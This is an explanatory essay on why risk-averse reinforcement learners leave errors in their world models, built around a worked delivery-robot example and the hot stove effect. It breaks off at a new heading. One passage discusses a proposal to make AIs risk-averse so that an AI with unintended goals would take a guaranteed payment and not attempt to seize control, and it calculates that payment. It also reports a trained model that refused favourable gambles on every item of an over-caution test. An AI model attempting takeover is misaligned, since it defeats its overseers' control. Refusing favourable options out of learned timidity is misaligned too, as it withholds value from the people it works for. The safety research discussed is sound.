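# How risk-averse learners can leave dangerous errors in their world models

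## How caution limits what a learner finds out

A risk-averse learner is a system that learns by acting and gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Engineers want such learners where some mistakes are too serious to make even once, as with a robot helicopter or a power grid. But a learner that avoids situations it is unsure of collects no data about them, so its mistaken beliefs about them can outlast training. If the environment later changes and forces the learner into those situations, it has to act on beliefs it has never tested. The question is when this leads to worse failures than a learner indifferent to risk would have suffered.

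### A learner that chooses its own data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems of this kind. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop, in which an agent picks an action, receives an observation from the environment, updates its internal state and picks again. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual formal version. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action using its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in each state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less.

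The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A learner with this aim is risk-neutral, so it gives the same value to a policy that always returns 5 and one that returns 0 or 10, each with probability one half.

The agent does not know the true transition and reward functions, so it has only a world model, meaning its beliefs about what each action does in each state and what reward it brings. Some agents explicitly fit this model to stored observations, actions and rewards. Others keep only estimates of how good each action is, and their beliefs are implicit in those estimates. In both cases, the beliefs come from the agent's experience in the situations its policy has led it to.

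An agent that acts for itself affects what data it learns from. A system that learns to label photographs does not, because somebody else collects them. If a rare disease is missing from the photographs, the system did not cause the omission. An agent's beliefs determine where it goes, and where it goes determines what it observes. Since it has only those observations to correct its beliefs, a false belief that keeps it away from a place also prevents it from finding the evidence against that belief.

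A learner normally corrects errors in its world model by exploring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Common exploration rules are crude. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some of the time, and R-max treats unexplored actions as though they were good. Both lead the agent to try unfamiliar actions regardless of what might happen. A cautious learner explores less, and how much less depends on what it is cautious about.

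### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment itself, so even someone who knows everything about a fair coin cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. Someone holding a bent coin does not know how often it lands heads, but can estimate it well from a few hundred tosses. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in telling the two apart with practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements.

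Learning can remove some dangers but not others. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which maps 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, uses the example of a hole in the ground. If the agent always moves exactly as it intends, the hole is dangerous only until the agent learns where it is. But if the agent sometimes slips at random, it can still fall in when it is near the edge, however much it has learned.

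A learner can be averse to chance, to ignorance or to both.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

The usual measure for a risk-averse learner is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a given worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. The idea comes from finance. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, define the same quantity for portfolio losses, as a replacement for a measure that gives only the threshold where the worst losses begin and ignores how large they get beyond it.

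A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 7, so a risk-neutral learner prefers it to a sure 5. A learner that maximises CVaR at the 20% level instead compares options by the average of their worst 20% of outcomes. For the gamble, half of that 20% is −20s and half is 10s, so the average is −5 and the learner takes the sure 5. Averaging over a smaller fraction makes a learner more cautious. For any fraction *a* of at least 0.1, the gamble's tail average is 10 − 3/*a*, which equals 5 when *a* is 0.6. A learner that averages over the worst 60% is therefore indifferent between the two options, and one that averages over a smaller fraction takes the sure 5.

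Acerbi and Tasche warn against the shortcut of averaging every outcome at or below the cut-off value. In this gamble, the cut-off for the worst 20% is 10, and no outcome is above 10. The shortcut therefore averages all the outcomes and gives 7, the ordinary average, with no extra weight on the bad outcomes.

CVaR is calculated from a probability distribution, which a learner has to take from its world model. If the model contains no record of anything going wrong, the distribution has no bad tail to average.

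### Aversion to not knowing

A different rule, worst-case choice over a set of models, deals with ignorance. The learner keeps every model that its data leave plausible, scores each action by its lowest expected return under any of them, and picks the action with the highest score. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build the set by relative likelihood, keeping each model whose likelihood given the data is at least a fixed fraction of the best-fitting model's.

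The same method applies to the gamble when the learner does not know the probability *q* of losing 20. The gamble's mean is 10 − 30*q*, so it beats a sure 5 only if *q* is below one in six. If the learner has seen the gamble played *k* times and it paid 10 every time, the best-fitting value of *q* is zero, and any other value explains the record (1 − *q*)^*k* times as well. With a threshold of one tenth, every *q* up to about 0.37 is still plausible after five such plays. The worst of these gives a mean of about −1, so the learner takes the sure 5. After thirteen such plays, it would choose the gamble.

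If the learner has to make those plays itself, it never makes even the first of the thirteen. With no data, every value of *q* is plausible, so the worst case is a certain loss of 20, and the learner always takes the sure 5.

Suppose instead that somebody else supplies plenty of data and *q* turns out to be close to 0.1. The worst-case learner now accepts the gamble, since even its least favourable model puts the mean near 7. The CVaR learner at the 20% level still refuses, because more data don't make the −20 outcomes any less likely. Aversion to ignorance fades as data come in, but it also stops the learner from collecting those data itself.

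Researchers have also developed softer versions of the worst-case rule. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and apply a risk measure such as CVaR to the return. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, find that a related approach tends to underestimate a policy's true value. The underestimate grows with stronger risk aversion and shrinks with more data. Risk measures like CVaR are mathematically close to the worst-case rule. CVaR at 20% equals the lowest expected return over all reweightings that multiply each outcome's probability by at most five, and this equivalence holds for whole plans as well as single gambles.

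An agent that is averse only to the risks it has estimated can behave very differently from one that also guards against errors in those estimates, as a small driving task from Löhr and colleagues shows. A short route to the target crosses three hazard cells. It earns more reward on average than a longer, safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agents plan from a fixed set of records in which ordinary cells are well sampled and each hazard cell appears only *k* times. An agent that maximises expected reward under its best estimate always takes the short route. An agent that applies CVaR to its best estimate also takes it if the records contain no crash, because its estimated crash probability is then zero. An agent that applies CVaR and also guards against every plausible crash probability never crashes, at any *k*.

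This is good evidence that aversion to bad outcomes is not enough to keep an agent out of places it knows little about. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the experimenters set *k* themselves. If the agents collected their own records, the doubly cautious one would keep *k* at zero permanently and be perfectly safe on this map. The agent with CVaR alone would drive in, crash sooner or later, and collect data. On the current map, the data doesn't seem worth the crash, and it could become so only if something changed, for instance if the detour closed.

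### When the environment changes

Distribution shift occurs when the states a system encounters, or the way its environment behaves, differ between training and use. Amodei and colleagues describe it as training on one distribution, p₀, and use on another, p*. They worry most about errors that come without warning. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. After a shift, they want a system to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

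A learner that keeps track of what it doesn't know can more easily recognize situations it isn't equipped to handle. But it can act cautiously only if a cautious action exists and it knows which one that is. Whether it knows this depends on what kind of mistake its world model contains.

The model may overestimate a danger by treating something safe as harmful. It may also underestimate one, either by treating something harmful as safe or by being wrong about how to get out of trouble. Consider a robot helicopter that has learned to avoid steep dives. If it could easily recover from them at its usual height, its model overestimates the danger, and the helicopter loses some speed by avoiding them. But it has never pulled out of a dive, so its model of how the controls respond in one is guesswork. If a gust throws it into a dive, it may crash because that model is wrong.

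Ordinary experience tends to correct underestimates of danger, because the agent acts on them and sees the results, but it tends to leave overestimates uncorrected. However, an agent that never gets into trouble never tests its beliefs about how to recover, so mistakes in those beliefs remain. Overestimates can also become harmful when the environment changes, because an agent that avoids a safe option relies on an alternative that the change may make dangerous.

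### Worse later, or worse in total

"Does caution backfire?" runs two questions together, and they can have opposite answers.

We can compare a cautious learner with a risk-neutral one by how badly each fails after the shift, or by total harm, which also includes damage done in training. Suppose the risk-neutral learner crashes six times in training and once after the shift, while the cautious one crashes once in training and four times after the shift. The cautious learner does worse after the shift, with four crashes to one, but does less harm in total, with five crashes to seven. Caution increases total harm only if it adds more damage after the shift than it prevents in training.

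How often caution during training causes more harm than it prevents depends a good deal on where the training takes place. In a simulator, a crash does almost no damage, so caution has little to prevent, and nearly all the harm that matters comes from errors that remain after training. Amodei and colleagues recommend simulated exploration for this reason, but note that simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. On a real road or with a real patient, mistakes during training do real damage, which caution can prevent. The length of use also matters, because a mistake that survives training can do harm once or every day for years, possibly in many copies of the same system.

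Much of the theory instead measures regret, the value a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Regret includes gains the learner passed up, so a cautious learner that always takes a guaranteed payoff of 5 over a gamble with a mean of 7 accumulates regret without harming anyone.

### Why researchers proposed caution

Amodei and colleagues list safe exploration as one of five practical problems that could cause accidents in machine-learning systems. An exploring agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and outside a video game some of those actions can destroy it or trap it in states it cannot leave. Programmers can write rules to prevent particular disasters, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and known in advance, but an agent that runs a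 power grid can fail in too many ways for programmers to write a rule for each one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses several remedies for unsafe exploration. The first is to replace expected return with a risk-sensitive criterion, by optimising the worst case, keeping the probability of very bad results small, or penalising variance. In 2016 nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks. The other remedies include expert demonstrations, simulators, and supervision by a human or a trusted policy. Demonstrations and simulators can give the learner information about dangerous places without sending it there, which a risk-sensitive criterion alone does not do. Distribution shift is another of the paper's five problems, and a remedy for unsafe exploration can make it worse.

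The current case for risk aversion is instead that it could serve as a failsafe if an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. In June 2026, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, proposed training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI with unintended goals might try to seize control. If it were risk-neutral and had an even chance of success, it would want more than half of everything in return for not trying. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for a small guaranteed payment.

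One recommended utility function over wealth *w* is 1 − e^(−α*w*), which has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion. It never rises above 1, so making a large prize enormous adds almost no utility. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI sees a 50% chance that rebellion succeeds and a 51% chance that humans keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. The AI prefers to cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) exceeds 0.50, so a payment of $394 is enough.

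The 2026 proposal would make an AI averse to gambles over its own resources, but not to unfamiliar states unless visiting them put those resources at stake. The utility function also adds no penalty for ignorance, since it gives the same score to a known 50% chance and a chance the AI only estimates at 50%. Forethought also argues that developers could pay such an AI to take other attitudes to risk in other quantities, much as hedge funds reward traders who are careful with their own savings for being bolder with the fund's money. By the same logic, developers could pay it to explore. Evidence that learners stay ignorant when they avoid unfamiliar states is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the proposal.

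This would matter if training for one kind of caution also produced the other. Forethought raises a similar worry, that risk-aversion training might make a model timid or unambitious in general. Early experiments show that the training generalizes, though imperfectly. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. With the best methods, the model chose the safe, cooperative option around 70% of the time, up from 2%. They consider this too inconsistent for a failsafe.

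In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be risk-averse, using a written self-description that includes the words "risk-averse, not timid". The models' general ability barely changed, but all four came to favour short-term reward more, and one turned down favourable gambles on every item of a test for over-caution. The tests cover gambles, attitudes and reasoning, but do not measure how readily a model investigates an unfamiliar environment.

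## A worked example of a delivery robot that avoids one road

The delivery robot in this example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The example is simple enough to check by hand and gives figures for both later failure and total harm. Roughly similar robots exist. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics' latest model drives itself on streets, bike lanes and sidewalks at up to 13 miles per hour, and that the company has adapted it for snow and ice.

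### Two roads

Two roads, A and B, lead from a depot to the same customers. The robot knows that each trip along Road A earns a reward of 1. It thinks the reward per trip along Road B is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.6. The true figure is 1.6, which the robot would learn from a single trip along B. Training lasts 100 trips.

A risk-neutral robot expects 1.2 from B, so it takes B, learns that B yields 1.6, and keeps taking it. A robot that follows the worst-case rule scores B at 0.8, the lower of the two possibilities, and takes A on all 100 trips.

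Planning over all 100 trips would not change the cautious robot's choice. It could try B once and then keep to whichever road is better, which would earn 160 if B is good and 99.8 if B is bad. Always taking A earns exactly 100. Because the robot judges each plan by its worst case, it compares 99.8 with 100 and chooses A, giving up a possible gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2.

That is a very strong form of caution, since a robot that planned ahead and put 90% of the weight on the bad possibility, instead of all of it, would value the trial at 105.8 and try the road. A robot that considers only one trip at a time would stay away with any weight above three quarters. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) derives a similar threshold for a decision maker who dislikes not knowing the odds. Such a person experiments with the uncertain option until their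 belief in it drops below the threshold, which depends partly on how strong the dislike is, and then takes the safe option. The cautious robot is an extreme case because it starts below the threshold and never experiments.

### Ice

Road B has ice on 5% of trips, and road A never does. When a robot meets ice, it can brake or steer. Braking on ice causes a crash half the time, but both robots' models give probability 1 to braking being safe. Steering is safe and has almost no downside. After one crash, a robot learns to steer on ice from then on.

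The crash rate is made up, but the mistake is real. Clear Roads' *Black Ice and Whiteouts* tells drivers who hit black ice not to brake, and to steer where they want to go if the car skids. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *winter driving* page likewise warns against slamming on the brakes in a slide.

On each trip along B, a robot that still brakes on ice has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of crashing. Its chance of getting through 100 trips without a crash is 0.975^100, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one crash is about 0.92. It crashes at most once, because it learns to steer from the first crash. If a crash in training counts as a harm of 10, the neutral robot's expected harm in training is about 9.2, compared with zero for the cautious robot.

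Most neutral robots that avoid a crash still meet ice. Only about 0.6% of robots would meet none in 100 trips. The average crash-free robot has braked on ice two or three times, so its own records now support the false belief.

After training, road A closes with probability *q*. If it closes, the robot must make 100 trips along B, where a crash now carries a penalty of 100, perhaps because the road has become crowded with pedestrians. If A stays open, the example ends when training ends.

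The cautious robot reaches the ice having learned nothing about it, and its expected harm after a closure is 0.92 × 100, or about 92. The neutral robot has learned nothing about the ice only if it never crashed in training, which has a probability of 0.08, so its expected harm is about 0.08 × 92, or 7. The cautious robot's expected harm after a closure is therefore more than twelve times the neutral robot's.

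### The condition for more harm in total

Total harm depends on how likely the closure is. Let *p* be the chance that the neutral robot crashes in training and *c* the cost of that crash. Let *P* be the chance that a robot which still brakes on ice crashes in the later period, and *L* the cost of a crash then. The expected totals are:

- cautious robot: *q* × *P* × *L*
- neutral robot: *p* × *c* + *q* × (1 − *p*) × *P* × *L*

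The cautious robot's total is larger when *p* × *q* × *P* × *L* exceeds *p* × *c*. The *p* cancels, which leaves

*q* × *P* × *L* > *c*.

A crash in training is worth accepting if it does less harm than it is expected to prevent later. In this example, that requires *q* × 92 to exceed 10, so caution does more total harm when the chance of closure is above about 0.11.

| Chance that A closes | Cautious robot's expected harm | Neutral robot's expected harm |
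|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.11 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 46.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 92.0 | 16.5 |

Since *p* cancels out, the length of training changes the size of the gap but not which robot does less harm. The frequency of ice in the later period can change both. With ice on one trip in 200, *P* falls to about 0.22, and caution does more harm only if the closure is more than 45% likely. With ice on one trip in 1,000, the expected harm after a closure is 4.9, which is less than the harm from a single training crash, so caution does less harm however likely the closure is. A danger can therefore be too rare to justify a crash to learn about it, even when a later crash would do ten times as much harm.

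The threshold also depends on what happens if A stays open. Suppose the robots make another 100 trips whether or not A closes, and the penalty for a crash is 100. The neutral robot then stays on B and risks its remaining 7 in both cases, and the threshold rises to about 0.18.

These totals exclude pay. The neutral robot earns 160 in training and the cautious one earns 100, a difference much larger than the cost of one crash. The cautious robot has more regret even if A never closes.

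Designers of experiments face a similar choice between losses now and losses later. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) considers a company that tests ways of ranking content on some users and then applies the winner to others. The company should concentrate on finding the best version if far more people will use it than take part in the test, and on treating the participants well if the reverse is true. The robot's inequality involves the same trade-off, but with the damage from a crash in place of the number of people.

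### Doubt about pay, certainty about braking

The cautious robot has no doubts about braking on ice, so the worst-case rule gives it no reason to brake any less than the neutral robot does. It avoids the ice in training because it is unsure of B's reward, and its confident error about braking therefore goes uncorrected. If both robots had known from the start that B's reward was 1.6, both would have driven there and learned about ice at the same rate. If they had known it was 0.8, both would have stayed on A. The robots differ only in how they handle uncertainty about this reward, which has nothing to do with crashes.

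A similar problem can affect a component that engineers add purely for safety. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic, a network that estimates how close an action will bring a robot to failure. Engineers usually train it on data from a policy whose only aim is to stay safe. In a task with a bag, that policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets little training on ordinary actions, such as dragging the bag along a table, that it must evaluate once in use.

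If a robot's sensors do not distinguish ice from wet tarmac, it could easily become certain that braking on ice is safe, because it would treat every safe stop on a wet stretch of road A as evidence about the ice on road B. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Shah, 2018) studies errors with this cause. Its agents lack the features needed to tell certain states apart, so they cannot predict their own mistakes in those states.

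Common measures of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, may not expose the error. One method is to train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as the measure. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this and related methods miss any error that the fitted models share. In their demonstration, an ensemble learned a curve with one steep, difficult region. The networks all got that region wrong in much the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and the error appeared instead as noise in the data.

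*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found the same problem after training ten networks to imitate a physical simulation of a car's bumper beam in a crash. On two of the five test cases, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and shared the same bias. In one of those cases, the ensemble's uncertainty band contained the correct value only 5% of the time, while a well-calibrated band of that width would contain it about 95% of the time.

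Disagreement between models is still useful for finding where their predictions are weakest. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the ensemble in a published world model for a four-legged robot and found that larger disagreement went with larger error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at a hundred steps ahead. But the spread of the predictions was much too small. Only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with an expected 68%. Multiplying the spread by a suitable factor largely fixed this for the published model, at least at one standard deviation. This would not help the delivery robot, because its models make identical predictions about braking, and a spread of zero stays zero when multiplied.

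### Equal crash costs

Suppose a crash has a harm of 10 in both periods. Caution then does more total harm only if *q* × *P* > 1, which is impossible. Even if A is certain to close, the cautious robot's total expected harm is 9.2 and the neutral robot's is 9.9. The cautious robot still has more expected harm after the closure, 9.2 to 0.7, because its one crash comes later than the neutral robot's. This is the clearest case of the two questions having opposite answers.

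In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general argument of this kind. He calls a setting low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little and developers can keep retraining the system on new data. When its inputs shift, the system may do badly for a while, but the total damage before it adapts is small. The original example is not low-stakes, because a single crash after the closure does 100 of damage before the robot has learned anything.

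The robot must keep learning after training to hold its expected crashes to at most one in 100 trips. If the developers freeze its policy when training ends, a robot that brakes on ice will keep doing so and crash an average of 2.5 times in 100 trips. *P* in the inequality then becomes 2.5. With equal costs, caution does more total harm if closure is more than 40% likely, and with the original costs a 4% chance is enough.

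### A small doubt about braking

Now suppose the cautious robot's set of plausible models includes one in which braking on ice causes a crash half the time. When the robot meets ice, the worst case for braking is an expected loss of 5 in training or 50 later, while steering has only a small loss. The robot compares the two and steers, so it never crashes, although it has never seen ice before. Caution is now at least as good on both questions, whatever the chance of closure.

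The worst-case robot ignores how likely the bad model is, provided the model stays in the set. The neutral robot weighs that likelihood, so if steering carries a penalty of 0.1, it brakes in training whenever it thinks the bad model is less than 2% likely. This difference is the example's strongest argument for worst-case caution, but the argument works only if the robot also knows that steering is safe. If another plausible model makes steering just as dangerous as braking, the worst cases are equal and the worst-case rule can't decide between them.

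Designers could try to make the set large enough that it always contains the truth. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, point out that when the underlying model is wrong, stretching the set to include the true process makes decisions overly conservative. They propose sets built around a more robust estimate, which did better than earlier methods on stock-ordering and investment problems. For the delivery robot, a larger set would probably also contain more reasons to stay off B, making the robot safer on ice but leaving it to learn even less about it.

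### Permission to stop or ask

Letting the cautious robot stop when it is unsure may not help much. Suppose that after A closes, it can wait at the depot and earn nothing. Its worst-case payment for taking B is 0.8, so it sets off rather than waiting. It does not stop on the ice either, because it is sure that braking is safe.

Letting the robot ask a person questions during training could even remove the protection it gets from avoiding B. It is unsure how much B pays, so it would ask about that. Once it learned that B pays 1.6, it would take B and in effect become the risk-neutral robot, with the same expected harm of 9.2 in training and the same knowledge afterwards.

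Stopping or asking for help prevents the crash only if something other than the robot's reported uncertainty triggers it. The trigger could be an unfamiliar situation, as in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), or a separate model of where the robot tends to go wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train such a model on feedback from an overseer and use it to decide when the agent should ask for help. If an unfamiliar patch of road made the robot call a person who told it to steer, that one call would reduce its harm to zero.

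### When B pays only 0.8

If B's true reward is 0.8, the neutral robot tries it once, finds it worse than A and goes back to A. It has a 2.5% chance of crashing on that trip. If it doesn't crash, it knows as little about B's danger as the cautious robot does. Its expected harm if A closes is about 90, compared with 92 for the cautious robot. The threshold for *q* is still 0.11, because *p* cancels as before, but the choice between the robots makes very little difference. Even if A is certain to close, caution adds only about 2 to total harm, compared with about 75 in the original example.

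So risk neutrality does not by itself make a robot well informed. The neutral robot in the original example learned about ice because the icy road happened to be the more rewarding one. A learner that is very good at earning reward soon stops visiting places that offer little of it, which in practice can leave it as ignorant of those places as caution would.

*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves a similar general result for repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. The smaller the regret a method guarantees while exploring, the larger the error it may make when it recommends one option at the end. A method keeps regret low by rarely trying poor options, but it needs to try every option often to make the best final recommendation.

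The closest formal match to the delivery robot is in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024). A learner works on one task, and then its designers change the goal or the set of permitted policies. The learner must propose a fixed policy for the new task using only the data it already has. In the hard cases Xu, Zhang and Murphy construct, the best policy for the first task avoids an action that may be the best one in the second. They prove that the loss per step in the second task can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the total regret in the first, so halving the later loss may require four times as much regret beforehand.

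They also ran simulations with a standard method that favours options it knows little about, which is nearly the opposite of caution. Its average regret in the first task fell towards zero, while its loss in the second stayed constant. When it chose at random on 10% of steps, it kept incurring regret in the first task, but its loss in the second went to zero. This is good evidence that the problem can arise without caution, though the losses are missed rewards and not crashes.

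Xu and colleagues also calculate how much extra exploration is worthwhile for a given weight on the second task. If the first task has *T* steps, extra exploration is unnecessary when the second task's weight is below about *T*^(3/4), and the learner should only explore when it is above about *T*^(3/2). For two tasks of equal weight, the best share of random steps shrinks as *T*^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that would be one step in ten for tasks of 1,000 steps. If crashes after the closure were more harmful, the robot's second task would have more weight.

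### A training crash that cannot be undone

The original example assigns a harm of 10 to a training crash that teaches the robot something useful. That number is too low if the crash kills somebody. Under the inequality, the neutral robot always does more total harm if the harm from the crash exceeds *P* × *L*, about 92, even when A is certain to close.

If a crash destroys the robot, the lesson is useful only if the data survive and reach another robot. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a system that records each catastrophic action, along with the state in which the agent took it, and prevents every agent that shares the record from repeating it.

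Suppose the developers train one robot and copy it into ten, all of which have to use B if A closes. If the ten do not share what they learn, the expected harm after a closure is ten times as large, while the harm from a training crash stays the same. Caution in training then does more total harm if the chance of closure is above about 1.1%. If the ten share every lesson immediately, they can have only one crash between them, and the threshold goes back up to about 10%.

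Jones reports that Coco's robots practise in a digital replica of a city before they meet real people. In such a replica *c* is close to zero, so if the replica modelled ice correctly, almost any chance of closure would justify the crash. But the cautious robot would still avoid road B in the replica unless something made it go that way.

### Whether one crash is enough

The assumption that one crash teaches the robot to steer favours the neutral robot, and real learners often learn less from a single crash. A robot that gives probability 1 to braking being safe cannot learn otherwise by ordinary Bayesian updating, which never raises a probability from zero. It needs some way to extend its model. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a method for an agent that reaches a state it had never allowed for. The agent gives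 the new state the average value of the states it already knows and learns from there. They prove that its regret grows about as slowly as that of the best methods for agents that know all the states in advance. But the average is a high first guess for a patch of ice, and the agent might need several crashes to correct it.

The robot also has to work out which action caused the crash. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this information, which they call a strong assumption. In their example, the fatal mistake comes many steps before the disaster, and nothing the agent does in between makes a difference. A delivery robot might attribute the crash to its speed or to road B in general. If it attributed the crash to the road, it would go back to A and never learn to steer.

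Learners can also forget dangers. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once the agent avoided them, they disappeared from its recent data, and further training overwrote what it had learned. *Trial without Error* (2017) found a related weakness in agents that a human overseer had protected from every catastrophe at the start of training. When the overseer stopped blocking bad actions and the agents received penalties for them instead, they still caused catastrophes at a low rate.

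To address this, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to predict imminent catastrophe, always taking half its training examples from a separate store of dangerous states. In their simple test environments, agents with this network avoided catastrophe indefinitely. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep a similar store for simulated four-legged robots. They reason that failures become rare as a policy improves, so a predictor trained mostly on recent data could lose the ability to predict them and do worse when conditions change.

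The neutral robot's training crash is less useful if the robot might forget what it learned. If it forgets with probability *f* between training and the closure, the condition becomes *q* × (1 − *f*) × *P* × *L* > *c*. If *f* is 50%, A's closure has to be about 22% likely, twice the original figure, for the cautious robot to do more harm in total.

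## The hot stove effect and which errors avoidance leaves in place

The cautious delivery robot never tried Road B, so its beliefs about the road never changed. Many learners try unfamiliar options but give up on the ones that start badly. Researchers in psychology and management call the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones.

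### One bad result and no second try

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) traced the effect to learners repeating what has worked and dropping what has not. When luck makes an option look better than it is, the learner tries it again, and later results bring the estimate down. But after bad luck the learner stops trying the option, so an estimate that is too low stays that way. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of people returning to restaurants they liked and avoiding those where they had a poor meal. Someone who visits a good restaurant on a bad night never finds out that the night was unusual.

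The hot stove effect works especially against risky options, because an option with variable results is more likely to start badly. A learner with no dislike of risk can therefore end up acting risk-averse. Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations are risk-averse by character or culture.

They also find that the bias shrinks when a learner adapts more slowly or remembers less reliably, because it then gives a disappointing option more chances. But it also persists longer with options that really are bad. Forgetting does some good when the danger was never real, although it made the delivery robot's training crash less useful.

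*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that repeatedly revises the software it uses to understand videos. Each possible direction for revision has a true advantage Δ over the current version. A first trial measures this advantage with a random error of standard deviation σ, and may also understate it by a fixed amount ω. If the measured advantage is not positive, the system drops the direction, and it reconsiders a dropped direction only with probability ρ. The probability that it loses the direction for good is

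Φ((ω − Δ)/σ) × (1 − ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If Δ equals σ, and both ω and ρ are zero, the system loses a good direction 16% of the time.

Under the same formula, caution increases the loss. If a cautious version of the system continues only when the first trial beats the current version by some margin, that margin has the same effect as ω. A margin of one σ therefore raises the loss from 16% to 50%. In one group of 12 real runs, six never expanded the budget available to them. This is consistent with the formula, but 12 runs are too few to establish that first trials understate a direction's value.

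### Fewer tries instead of none

A bad start often leads a learner to try an option less often rather than abandon it. For example, a firm that has had poor experiences with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them. Denrell (2020) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias persists even when the learner keeps trying the option occasionally.

In the basic version, a learner draws *k* payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and averages them. If the average is above a cut-off *c*, the learner draws *h* more payoffs. Otherwise it draws only *l* more. It then averages everything it has seen, and the expected value of this final average is

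−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / [√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)] × e^(−*c*²*k*/2σ²).

A learner draws two payoffs from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Its final average has an expected value of −0.141, a downward bias, and 58.7% of such learners end with an average below the true mean. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows fivefold to −0.705, while the share of learners below the true mean stays about the same. If learners never draw again after a negative start, so that *l* is zero, the formula gives a bias of −0.235 for a standard deviation of 1.

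The bias arises because the first two draws keep more weight after a bad start. A learner whose first two draws average +1 draws ten more payoffs, so the first two make up only a sixth of its data and its expected final average is 1/6. A learner whose first two draws average −1 draws only one more, so the first two make up two-thirds of its data and its expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, so learners underestimate the payoff on average.

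Denrell extends the result to any payoff distribution, as long as a better start leads to a larger second sample. After *k* first draws and *n* later ones, the first average has a weight of *k*/(*k* + *n*), and the bias equals the covariance between the first average and this weight. The covariance is negative because a lower first average leads to fewer later draws and therefore keeps more weight. Learners that give recent payoffs extra weight have a similar bias. It disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling, but a learner that stops can keep its error permanently.

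The cut-off *c* can also represent caution, since a cautious learner might want a better start before committing to many more tries. Raising *c* from 0 to 1 in the worked case shrinks the bias from −0.141 to −0.052 but raises the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.46 to 0.52, because only about 8% of learners now take the larger sample. Those who stop early include many whose first results were too good, so overestimates remain as well as underestimates.

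### Bayesian learners

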